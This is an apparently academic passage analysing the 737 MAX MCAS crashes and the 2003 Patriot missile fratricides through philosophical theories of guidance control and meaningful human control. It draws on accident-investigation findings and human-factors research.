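The aircraft took off from Jakarta at 6.20 the next morning with 189 people aboard. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on for most of the flight. Because the aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, the captain's display soon showed different values for both from the first officer's. The first officer asked whether the captain intended to return to the airport and got no answer. When the captain called for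 the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the steps pilots perform before opening a checklist, the first officer did not respond.

About two minutes after lift-off the flaps were fully retracted, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. KNKT's chronology does not name MCAS at this point, but the conditions and the size of the movement match it. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended one step, and he trimmed nose-up. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, and for nearly three minutes the crew had to deal with only brief automatic trim movements. The flaps were then retracted again. KNKT found no discussion of this on the voice recording, so there is no sign that either pilot had connected the flaps with the problem.

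MCAS activated 21 times in the next five and a quarter minutes. The captain countered nearly all of these activations within seconds, usually with three to seven seconds of nose-up trim. The stabiliser positions that KNKT gives for this period are all between 4.5 and 6.3 units, and the aircraft stayed close to 5,000 feet. The first officer had needed more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed after the captain called for it, and was reading it while answering air traffic controllers, who changed the aircraft's heading six times. The cutout switches were in a different checklist, for a runaway stabiliser, which is one that moves when nobody has commanded it to. KNKT found that the crew never identified their problem as a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manual, and the crew's training had not covered it.

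At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT does not record the captain explaining the trimming he had been doing. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when the first officer faced his first MCAS activation.

| MCAS starts | MCAS runs for | First officer then trims nose-up for | Stabiliser after MCAS (units) | Force on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
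| 6.31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 6.31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6.31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

In less than a minute, the first officer of Lion Air Flight 610 applied ten seconds of nose-up trim against 23 seconds of nose-down trim from MCAS. The captain was on the radio, explaining that the instruments all showed different altitudes. The first officer told him twice that the aircraft was flying down, and he replied that it was OK. Ten seconds later the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The recordings end at 06:31:55. The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone aboard.

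### Ethiopian Airlines 302

At 8.38 a.m. on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people aboard. The captain was 29 and had flown 8,122 hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had flown 361 hours in total. Shortly after take-off, the reading from the left angle-of-attack vane jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right vane's stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude displays began to read too low.

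The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot, failed, and asked "What's going on?" A third attempt succeeded at about 1,000 feet, and the autopilot stayed on for 32 seconds. A false angle-of-attack reading had produced a false minimum speed, and the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate to it. Meanwhile, the captain called for the flaps to be raised. Either the autopilot or the extended flaps was enough to keep MCAS from operating, and the aircraft lost both within four seconds. The autopilot disconnected at 8:39:56, and MCAS activated at 8:40:00, as the flaps reached the up position.

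The first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds and took the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force but trimmed nose-up for only two seconds, which brought the stabiliser to 2.3. Five seconds later MCAS started again. This time he held the switch for nine seconds, which stopped MCAS early and undid the second movement but left most of the first in place.

The first officer then suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They flipped the switches at about 08:40:38, less than 40 seconds after MCAS first activated. MCAS issued a third command five seconds later, but the stabiliser did not move. The pilots had stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, the engines were near take-off thrust, and the electric trim no longer worked.

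For the next two and a half minutes the captain, often with the first officer's help, held the nose up by force. The nose rose when both men pulled and fell when only one did. The aircraft passed its speed limit of 340 knots and settled between 360 and 375. At 8:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it by hand. About seven seconds after extending the handle of the trim wheel, he reported that this was not working either. Returning the stabiliser to its position before MCAS first operated would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel, and EAIB notes that the wheel can be harder to turn in some flight conditions. The captain asked for a course back to the airport. At 8:42:54 he identified the left vane as the faulty part.

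Ten seconds later he said that they were not getting enough pitch, and then "Put them up." The voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. EAIB concluded that the crew had turned the switches back on, because the flight recorder then registered two short electric trim inputs, which it could do only with both switches in their normal position. The pilots could not regain electric trim without also allowing MCAS to move the stabiliser, which is the same kind of problem that a Patriot crew has with its launchers on standby in automatic mode.

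The pilots' last two trim inputs were short and hardly changed the trim. Five seconds later, MCAS ran for five seconds and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped, and the pilots could not raise it by pulling on the column. EAIB gives the greatest force they applied as 110 pounds in its summary and 180 pounds in its detailed history of the flight. The recordings ended 23 seconds after MCAS began this last activation, when the aircraft was diving at more than 40 degrees and about 500 knots.

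### What the investigators blamed, and where they disagreed

KNKT and EAIB both state that they investigated to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability, so their lists of causes do not establish who was responsible.

KNKT considered the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. It named nine contributing factors, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, an article for Cranfield University, summarises its conclusion as being that Boeing was the catalyst but that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. DW, the German broadcaster, reported several of the findings:

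- MCAS relied on a single sensor.
- Boeing and the regulators had relied on assumptions about pilots' responses that followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.
- Maintenance staff had calibrated the sensor improperly.
- Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the faults on earlier flights.

EAIB's account of causes was much narrower, giving repeated MCAS activations triggered by a false reading as the probable cause. According to Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*, its ten contributing factors concern flaws in MCAS's design, Boeing's mistaken belief that pilots would respond appropriately, and Boeing's inadequate answers to questions after the Lion Air crash. The article also reports that the French and American investigators generally agreed with EAIB about MCAS's role but thought EAIB had paid too little attention to the pilots. The US National Transportation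 Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its comments on its own website because EAIB had left them out of the final report.

BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, had read out the recorders for EAIB and made the most detailed objections about the crew. It argued that their actions before MCAS first operated were part of the chain of events. When a stick shaker activates, pilots are supposed to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle (which sets engine power automatically), and lower the nose. This crew only lowered the nose. The checklist for unreliable airspeed then called for 80 per cent engine power, but they left it at about 94 per cent. BEA held that the resulting speed, together with too little use of the electric trim, made the forces on the column and the hand wheel unmanageable. It wanted EAIB to add these points to the contributing factors, along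 with the fact that the airline had distributed the information on MCAS issued after the Lion Air crash only through an electronic system that could not show whether pilots had understood it.

The power setting is BEA's strongest point, because it helps to explain why the cutout switches did not save the aircraft. But the false reading also contributed to the excessive power. The autothrottle should have reduced power after take-off, but the two sides' airspeed data differed so much that the flight management computer stopped sending it valid commands. EAIB found that the pilots received no explicit alert about this. A crew following the checklist would have set the power by hand, but the failure that made the checklist necessary had also disabled the automatic reduction they were used to.

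BEA's criticism of the trimming rests partly on simulator sessions in which pilots found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. Those pilots were taking part in an MCAS investigation and may well have known what to expect. BEA also describes the first officer as overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, though he suggested using the cutout switches. BEA regretted that EAIB had published the cockpit transcript without the parts that showed his difficulties.

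EAIB and BEA also disagreed about why the vane failed. In a passage of its analysis quoted by AirInsight, EAIB attributes the accident to sensor failures caused by production quality defects, and adds that MCAS would not have activated without them. BEA replied that the sensor manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, had reached the opposite conclusion from wind-tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis of how the vane could break, and that the only possible cause was an impact by a foreign object, most likely a bird, that broke off the vane and severed its heater wires.

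EAIB objected that Collins had not examined possible electrical faults, such as damaged wiring or poor grounding. EAIB's investigators walked part of the runway and found neither a bird nor a vane. The missing bird is weak evidence against a bird strike, because airport staff remove dead animals at once to avoid attracting others, though the staff also reported finding none. An anti-ice caution lit up about four seconds after the left sensor's reading began to go wrong. Severed heater wires would explain the caution, but it does not rule out an electrical fault affecting both the heater and the sensor. The tests favour BEA's explanation, but EAIB is right that Collins did not test the electrical alternatives.

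## The operator as the mechanism

None of the inquiries into the four accidents used Fischer and Ravizza's definitions. The verdicts on control below come from applying those definitions to facts that investigators gathered for other purposes, while the verdicts on error and discipline come from investigators, officials and outside experts. Control and error are connected, because anyone who accuses an operator of error assumes that he had enough control to do better.

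### The Tornado crew

The soldiers who fired at the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, got no reply to their IFF query and had about a minute to decide. One could describe their response as a drill or as a judgement, and the result of the test depends on which description one uses.

If it was a drill, the mechanism runs from the symbol, through the unanswered query, to the launch. With that mechanism held fixed, a friendly aircraft with a working transponder would reply and the crew would not fire, so the drill responds to friendliness through that one channel. If the transponder were dead, the crew would fire, because the drill had no step at which anyone would have considered anything else about the aircraft. Such a drill does not meet the requirement of regular receptivity, which includes recognising some moral reasons.

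Good evidence supports this description. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew was fully trained, but the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq, or on spotting false alarms. Hawley reports that the Army's post-war board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews had to perform set procedures correctly to join the duty rotation, and Hawley argues that this made them brittle in the same way as the software, because neither could cope with unforeseen situations.

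If the launch was a judgement, the mechanism is the deliberation of two trained adults. They would have had reason to hold fire if headquarters had told them that Tornados were descending towards Ali Al Salem, if a transponder had replied, or if the symbol had changed. Nobody has suggested that they would have ignored such a reason. They would also have recognised the lives of two allies as a moral reason not to fire. On this description their mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive and their own, so they had guidance control of the launch.

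The Patriot operators did not know the truth about the target. Philosophers since Aristotle have treated ignorance and lack of control as separate excuses, and the theory of guidance control covers only control. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle is in full control of what she does but is not to blame.

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not at fault for it. The crew's ignorance seems blameless. The best evidence against them is the British Board's finding that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, but they had no way of knowing this, waiting was dangerous, and they had complied with the rules of engagement.

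Other crews held fire, which shows that Patriot training did not abolish judgement, but Alpha Battery's officers had more time than the crew that shot down the Tornado. That crew had a minute to decide and nothing to prompt doubt, so it was probably closer to following the drill.

Todd and Tognazzini's stricter version of receptivity complicates the distinction between control and knowledge. It requires the agent to be able to recognise the reason actually present, which here was that two allied airmen were in the aircraft. Nothing in the cabin could have shown the crew this, so by this standard they lacked guidance control even if they deliberated carefully. Unlike Tony, who misses the reason because of a defect in himself, the crew missed it because their equipment did not show it. If that kind of inability also removes control, almost every blameless mistake becomes a loss of control,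 which seems too broad.

### The F/A-18

For the F/A-18, the verdict depends on whether anyone ordered a launch. According to The Washington Post's account of Central Command's findings, the command centre did. If so, the tactical director was in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. He based his decision on consistent but false reports, so he had guidance control of the launch but his ignorance excuses him.

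In Hawley's version, the director ordered the launchers to ready so that the batteries could prepare, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. The order responded to reasons, since he would not have given it without an apparent threat. If he had begun to doubt that the track was a missile, he would have had a reason not to fire, but he might well have given the same order, because readying the launchers would normally leave time for another look. The missiles would have launched anyway. On this version he had guidance control of the order but not of the launch, because nobody deliberated about whether to fire.

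If Riggs's sources are right, the soldiers at the console of the battery that fired had only changed the launchers' status, so they had even less control.

The tracing condition depends partly on whether the director had forgotten how the system would respond or had never known. A director who forgot had been in a position to understand, but one who was never taught may not have been.

### The recommended reprimand

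According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the director for not terminating the engagement. The charge does not depend on whether he had meant to fire, because it concerned what he failed to do after the launch. Riggs reports that the crew could have called up data on the target's speed, which gives the charge some support. But White's aircraft was hit within ten seconds of his reporting the launch, so the director had very little time to find that data and act on it.

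Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted for two reasons. First, the board knew the target was an F/A-18, so evidence that looked decisive to its members may not have looked decisive at the time. Second, the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged trust in the system. The second reason is stronger because it holds even if the evidence was clear. A person who has learned to treat the computer's classification as settled is unlikely to look for signs that it is wrong.

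Central Command said in December 2004 that it had no plans to punish anyone. A spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, told the Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". This does not contradict Hawley's account, because commanders can decline to issue a reprimand that a board recommends. Central Command gave no reasons, so its decision does not show that the director lacked control. White's father, a former combat pilot, cited the pressures of combat in saying that he did not hold the soldiers responsible, but such pressures can reduce blame without removing control.

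### Supervising an automated system

Hawley also concludes more generally that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. A crew in semi-automatic mode that approves every engagement the computer proposes shoots at exactly the targets that automatic mode would have shot at. If the computer proposes an engagement despite a reason not to fire, the crew still approves it. Each launch requires the crew's consent, but that consent does not make the outcome any more responsive to reasons.

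Hawley says officials considered the military's requirement for "positive human control" met even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. This is a strong argument against treating an operator's presence as proof of control. But his claim slightly exaggerates how little control the Patriot crews of 2003 exercised, since Alpha Battery did not fire when the system showed it a ballistic missile.

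Better training may not be enough. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what adequate training would mean for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers, based on human-factors research, that people are very poor at this. They cannot stay highly alert for long while nothing happens, and a long run of correct results makes them check less. When something goes wrong, they notice it later and take longer to act than someone who has been doing the task by hand. Simulators help only partly, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would need to intervene.

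Research on cars supports the same conclusion. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which drivers who only monitored the automation became less vigilant and reacted more slowly. Other studies it cites found that people feel less like the cause of events as automation increases, and that people who do not feel they caused something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. These findings suggest that a soldier or driver may fail to take responsibility for the system because the job gives them so little to do, not because they are evading responsibility.

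Their own experiment tested what happens when a driver has to correct the automation. In a driving simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road while the car steered. In every automated run the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a collision. The experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering. In one, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. In the other, the automation gave way as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force, and began to take over again after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

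The more drivers and the automation pulled against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. They also felt less in control when the car resisted their steering or seemed to intend something different. Gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go had a positive effect.

The study measured how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. The participants were aged 23 to 36, came from one university's community and knew the automation might fail. Each run lasted under two minutes, so the experiment could not test vigilance over a long watch. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The second steering arrangement still resembles MCAS, which stopped when a pilot pressed the trim switches and started again five seconds after the pilot released them. Unlike the drivers, who knew they were sharing the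 wheel with a machine, the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

### The pilots of Lion Air 610

The research on vigilance fits the Patriot crews better than the MAX pilots. The Lion Air captain was flying by hand and fully occupied. He answered nearly all of the MCAS activations with nose-up trim because the nose was dropping, so he recognised a reason and acted on it. His actual conduct is enough to show that his mechanism was reasons-responsive, without imagining other scenarios. But KNKT notes that the pilots were reacting to the growing force on the control column, not to MCAS itself. The captain responded to the effects of the false sensor reading without identifying it.

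Fischer and Ravizza hold that control over a consequence, as opposed to an act, also requires the process leading from a person's movements to the outcome to be responsive, so that different movements would have produced a different outcome. The stabiliser responded to some movements and not others. Pulling the column did not stop it, and a short press on the trim switches stopped it for only five seconds. KNKT lists three responses that would have worked: restoring the trim completely each time, using the cutout switches, or leaving the electric trim alone. Leaving the trim alone is nearly the opposite of what a pilot would try when the nose is dropping. The cutout switches were within reach, but they gave the crew no more control over the stabiliser than a key hidden under the floorboards gives a man locked in a room control over whether he leaves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado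 did not know what they were shooting at, but they knew that pressing the button would launch a missile, whereas the Lion Air pilots did not know how their own aircraft would respond to their actions. This kind of ignorance reduces people's control as well as excusing what they do without control.

The strongest evidence of operator error on this flight is that the captain held the aircraft's altitude and the first officer could not. KNKT concluded that the captain's training or experience had taught him to keep trimming until the force on the control column was gone, and that the first officer's had not. Instructors had recorded that the first officer struggled with manual flying in 2016 and misunderstood stall recovery in 2017. Lion Air addressed such problems with additional briefing or rehearsal, which KNKT judged ineffective.

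However, the comparison between the two men is unfair. The captain had several minutes to get used to the activations, whereas the first officer took over without an explanation, which Lion Air's procedures did not require the captain to give. By the end, the first officer was also pulling with more than 100 pounds of force, and the regulations allow no more than 75 pounds, even briefly.

### The flight before

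The evening before flight 610, another crew flew the same aircraft from Bali as flight 043 and landed safely with the same fault, although the stick shaker was active for about 96 minutes. Their safe landing was an early argument for operator error. Fortune (2018) reported that the data showed flight 610 had been controllable for about ten minutes. Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told the magazine that he wanted to know why one crew could cope and the next could not.

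One difference was that an off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX was in the cockpit's spare seat. The Los Angeles Times (2019), citing two people familiar with the investigation, reported that he had diagnosed the problem and told the crew to cut power to the trim motor. According to KNKT's final report, he warned that the aircraft was diving, but it was the captain who then noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and decided to use the cutout switches. KNKT's version deserves more weight because it is the official account and draws on the crew's recollections and the flight recorder. In both versions, the crew had an extra pilot who was free to watch the aircraft.

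The captain of flight 043 had other advantages:

- An engineer had told him before take-off about the earlier instrument faults and the new left sensor, and he mentioned the sensor in his briefing to the crew.
- When the warnings began, he compared the displays, decided that his own were wrong and handed the controls to the first officer, which left him free to look for the cause.
- He declared an urgent situation to air traffic control.

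Even so, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations passed before the crew used the cutout switches. A few minutes later the captain turned the power back on, saw the stabiliser start moving nose-down almost immediately, and cut the power again. The test showed him that the electric trim was causing the movement.

The crew of flight 610 did none of these things. The voice recording has no discussion of the earlier faults, the captain kept flying while the first officer looked for a checklist, and they did not declare an emergency. About three and a half minutes before the end, the captain did tell a flight attendant to fetch an engineer who was travelling as a passenger. The recorder picked up a sound like the cockpit door opening, and then the captain asking someone to look at what had happened. If the engineer came in, he did not help the crew find the cause.

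Flight 043 is close to a real example of the scenario that Fischer and Ravizza's definition requires, in which the same kind of mechanism meets a sufficient reason and responds to it. Whether it is one depends on how narrowly one defines the kind of mechanism. If the mechanism is a Lion Air crew working through a confusing set of warnings, flight 043 shows that such a mechanism could respond correctly. If it also includes what the captain knew beforehand and whether anyone was free to watch, flights 043 and 610 had different mechanisms, and the success of the first is little evidence about the second.

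The captain of flight 043 committed one of the clearest breaches of a rule by any of the pilots. Lion Air's manual specifically listed stick-shaker warnings as reportable, but after landing the captain did not tell the engineers about the stick shaker. The captain did not mention the cutout switches either, and they were back in their normal position, which removed a clue. KNKT counted the missing information among the factors that contributed to the crash of flight 610. The captain did send the company an electronic safety report, which mentioned that the automatic trim had run in the wrong direction. The safety department acknowledged it at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after flight 610 had crashed.

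He clearly had guidance control of what he wrote, since he was on the ground and knew what had happened. His excuse is again partly ignorance. He thought the stick shaker resulted from the airspeed problem he had reported, and KNKT attributes the omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the faults were related.

### What the November 2018 notices changed

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent all MAX operators a bulletin reminding pilots how to disable the system in an emergency, and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, issued an emergency directive. The Ethiopian pilots therefore had access to information that neither Lion Air crew had. The table compares the three crews.

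| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official information about the danger | None | None | Notices of November 2018 |
| Pilot flying during the MCAS activations | First officer | Captain, then first officer | Captain |
| Time taken to use the cutout switches | About 3 min 40 s | Never used | Under 40 s |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

The Ethiopian crew was by far the quickest to use the cutout switches, which suggests that the notices had some effect. Their mechanism recognised the relevant reason and acted on it. Yet the stabiliser was still far out of trim when they cut the power, and they could not move it back by hand. They needed to know to restore the trim with the electric trim switches before cutting the power.

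The notices therefore weaken the excuse of ignorance but do not remove it. The pilots knew about the cutout switches, but it is unclear whether they understood why the order of the steps mattered. French and American investigators suggested that Ethiopian Airlines had not ensured that its pilots were adequately trained in Boeing's recommended measures, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. If so, the notices make the airline more responsible than the pilots, since receiving a document is different from practising a procedure with a stick shaker going off.

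### The case against the Ethiopian crew

Some experts blamed the pilots before investigators had published the sequence of events. Steve Wallace, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times that after the Lion Air crash one would expect every MAX pilot to know how to turn the system off. The newspaper asked why the Ethiopian crew had not done so, but the recorders later showed that they had. Jeffrey Guzzetti, who had also directed accident investigations at the FAA, called it "simply implausible" that the MCAS flaw alone could bring down an airliner with a trained crew. He was right that other things had gone wrong, but one of them was the sensor failure, which the crew did not cause.

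The French investigators made a better case, which concerns the minutes before MCAS first operated. BEA faulted the crew's response to the stall warning and the engine power, and criticised the captain for insisting on the autopilot, according to FlightGlobal. Engineering simulations indicated that the pilots would have seen messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, which should have led them to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role in the accident than the mistakes in design and certification.

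John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked on safety for Airbus, told AviationPros that leaving out such factors meant missing important safety lessons. His argument is a good reason to investigate the pilots' actions, but it does not show that the pilots were to blame.

The EAIB took nearly the opposite view. Its probable cause, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, describes the MCAS activation system as "unrecoverable". That is wrong as a general description, because the crew of flight 043 recovered from 12 activations, but it is fair for the last activation on the Ethiopian flight, when the aircraft was already too fast and too far out of trim to recover.

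If BEA's criticisms are correct, they support the claim that the pilots had guidance control during the first phase of the flight. A moderately reasons-responsive mechanism can miss some reasons and ignore others, and this crew recognised the stall warning and lowered the nose. They could also have reduced engine power, although the loss of the automatic reduction partly excuses them for not doing so.

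The criticism of the captain for insisting on the autopilot is weaker, because the autopilot also kept MCAS from operating, though he had no way of knowing that.

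## The software as the mechanism

Judging the operators meant estimating what people would have noticed and done in slightly different circumstances. This step is easier for software, because holding the mechanism fixed means keeping the same rules and changing only the inputs. The relevant rules are the Patriot's logic for classifying and engaging tracks and the original MCAS control law. The inquiries established most of what the software would have done with different inputs, but as with the operators, the verdicts on control come from applying the philosophers' conditions to the inquiries' findings.

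### What the Patriot's logic responded to

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile after analysing its speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and whether it was flying in a pair. The Ministry of Defence summary also includes the lack of an IFF reply.

| What changes | What the Patriot would have done |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's transponder answers the Mode 4 query | No missile symbol and no engagement |
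| The Tornado begins its descent later | Probably no missile symbol at that moment |
| The criteria cover only the missiles Iraq was known to have | Probably no missile symbol |
| Headquarters knows that the aircraft is friendly | The same symbol, because the battery had no data link |

The British Board of Inquiry explicitly stated the result in the first row. The second row is an inference from the board's findings about the descent.

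Narrower criteria would have replaced the rule itself, and with it the mechanism, so they are not evidence that the 2003 logic was responsive. Criteria limited to missiles Iraq was known to have would also have missed any that it had bought secretly.

According to Hawley, the engagement logic in the F/A-18 case depended on the false classification, the engagement mode and the status of the launchers, but not on what the tactical director meant by his order.

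### What MCAS responded to

The FAA (2020) described the original control law and its faults when it approved the redesign. The next table assumes that the left flight control computer was controlling MCAS, as it was on both accident flights.

| What changes | What the original MCAS would have done |
|---|---|
| The right vane gives a normal reading, or any other | No difference |
| The pilot trims nose-up | Stopped at once, then moved the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilot let go |
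| The left vane gives an impossible reading | Activated, as for any high reading |
| Earlier activations have already moved the stabiliser far nose-down | Moved it again by the same amount |

The right vane gave a normal reading on both flights. In *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair*, Bergstra and Burgess (2019) point out that MCAS could act on one sensor even when the other gave a very different value and the aircraft's own systems had detected that the readings were unreliable. They argue that listing which components supplied data and which data the software used would have revealed the flaw.

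The Ethiopian aircraft's left vane indicated an impossible 74.5 degrees during an ordinary climb. According to the FAA, the unit that passes on the vane's reading stops marking the data as valid when it detects an electrical fault in the sensor's circuit, such as a break or a short. It cannot detect a bent vane or a badly calibrated sensor, so it passes on their readings as valid. The FAA calls these readings "valid erroneous" data, where "valid" means only that the unit has detected no electrical fault.

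The pilot's trim was the only one of these inputs that reflected a person's judgement. A pilot who trims nose-up against MCAS has reason to think the nose is too low. However brief that input was, the control law treated its end as the signal to start trimming nose-down again, which defeated the pilot's reason for trimming.

The software in both systems relied on indirect signs of things that matter to people. The Patriot's software used a transponder reply as the sign of a friendly crew and a launcher's status as the sign of a decision to fire. The 737 MAX's software used a vane's position to determine the angle at which the wing met the air. These inputs were usually accurate, but when one was wrong, the software had almost no other information to use.

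### Whether stand-ins are enough

Both systems fail Fischer and Ravizza's definition, because receptivity requires recognising reasons, some of them moral, and neither system recognised any. The tracking condition is easier to meet, because a device can satisfy it without understanding anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that no device is perfect, and say that in practice people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable its responses must be.

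A system can have a good record while responding to the wrong property, as the image classifier that relied on snow did. The Patriot could therefore have had this fault even if its record in Iraq met any reasonable threshold, as a defender could argue. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set in the Falklands War, a British naval defence system classified an incoming Argentinian Exocet as friendly because Britain's French allies used the same type of missile. The Patriot made the opposite error with the Tornado. It responded to a flight profile that some missiles share with a descending aircraft, and only the IFF reply could have corrected it. Mode 4 had a poor record, so this correction was unreliable in the cases where the logic most depended on it.

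The tracking condition also requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, and testing had shown the reverse for the Patriot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the automated logic could misclassify tracks, and that later software upgrades did not fully fix the causes. The logic therefore tracked the presence of Iraqi ballistic missiles well but the presence of friendly aircraft badly. Crews needed it to do both, so it did not meet the tracking condition in the circumstances of 2003.

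MCAS fails at tracking more plainly. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, breaks tracking into three tasks: identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and acting on the balance. MCAS could not weigh reasons. A pilot pulling back with 90 pounds of force is strong evidence that the nose should not go lower, but Boeing had suspended the protection that would have let the pull interrupt MCAS's nose-down command.

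The mechanism has to include the angle-of-attack vane as well as the MCAS code, because the vane connects the code with the state of the aircraft. If the mechanism is the code alone, then it responded correctly to the reading it received and the sensor was at fault. But it was then responding only to a number, and numbers are not reasons for anyone. The code and vane together did not track the angle of attack on either flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, writing before the MAX crashes, count accidents caused by false sensor data among the cases in which a system fails to behave as the relevant human reasons require.

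Kozlovski's main argument is that reasons sometimes fail to favour a single course of action, even after careful weighing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have faced such a case in the minute they had to decide, since holding fire risked their own lives and firing risked someone else's. The Patriot's logic could not represent such a close call, because it either displayed a missile symbol or did not. This is an example of the brittleness Hawley describes.

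### Whose reasons the system should track

The definition does not specify whose reasons are "the relevant reasons". According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under control without tracking its operator's reasons if it sufficiently tracks those of someone else along the chain, such as a designer or a legislator. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats whose reasons should count as mostly a matter for society, and argues that nobody should fix the choice once and for all.

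Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a scale in 2020 that orders reasons by their distance from the action. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, quotes their example of a car that steers right. The driver intends to leave the motorway because she plans to go home, and she plans to go home because she wants an early night before work. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, and the plan to get home safely is a more distal one. A system can respond to one and not the other. As Baum and colleagues explain, an automated car might brake, merge and give way correctly without responding to the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

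If proximal reasons count, the Patriot passes the test in the Tornado case, at least if the battery was in semi-automatic mode, because the crew intended to launch at the track and the missile launched. On Hawley's account, it fails in the F/A-18 case because the director intended only to prepare. MCAS passes while the pilot holds the trim switch and fails five seconds after he releases it. If distal reasons count, all four events fail the test, because the Patriot crews aimed to protect coalition forces and the pilots aimed to land.

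A system can count as under control even more easily when it is judged by the intentions of people further from its operation. Boeing's engineers wanted MCAS to move the stabiliser whenever the angle-of-attack reading was high, and it did so on both flights. By that standard, almost any program that runs as written is under control.

Veluwenkamp argues that intentions are the wrong thing to track. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, but it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. He argues that reasons-responsive theories must concern normative reasons, because an addict who cannot stop taking a drug is responding to a desire for it but cannot respond to the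 fact that stopping would make for a better life. Both near and distant reasons on the proximity scale can be of either kind.

His argument is persuasive, and the Tornado case supports the same conclusion. The crew's motivating reason to fire was their belief that a missile was approaching, which came largely from the symbol on the screen. If control required only that the Patriot do what the crew were motivated to do, the system could give them a false belief, act on it and still count as under their control. The Patriot fails the normative standard because there was no missile. The engagement of the F/A-18 and MCAS on both flights also fail it, because no crew member, engineer or commander had a good reason to want any of these outcomes.

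That agreement creates the problem that Veluwenkamp raises in the second half of his paper. Some moral theories hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. Classical utilitarianism is the best-known example. If visiting my mother is worth doing only because it produces happiness, then producing as much happiness by visiting someone else's mother is just as good a reason. On such a theory, the two airmen in the Tornado gave the crew, the programmers and the generals the same reason not to destroy it. Asking whose reasons the software failed to track then tells us nothing about who was responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

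- Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting many moral theories.
- Track motivating reasons after all, and give up the support of the theories of responsibility that inspired the condition.
- Let tracking establish only whether the system responds properly, and let tracing alone determine who is responsible. He finds this the most plausible.

Baum and colleagues defend a version of the first reply, holding that people's roles give them reasons of their own. For example, a research supervisor who uses an AI agent to answer her messages has a commitment to her students that a stranger does not have, so an agent that tracks this commitment is tracking *her* reasons. They concede that this reply limits the framework to cases where someone has such a role.

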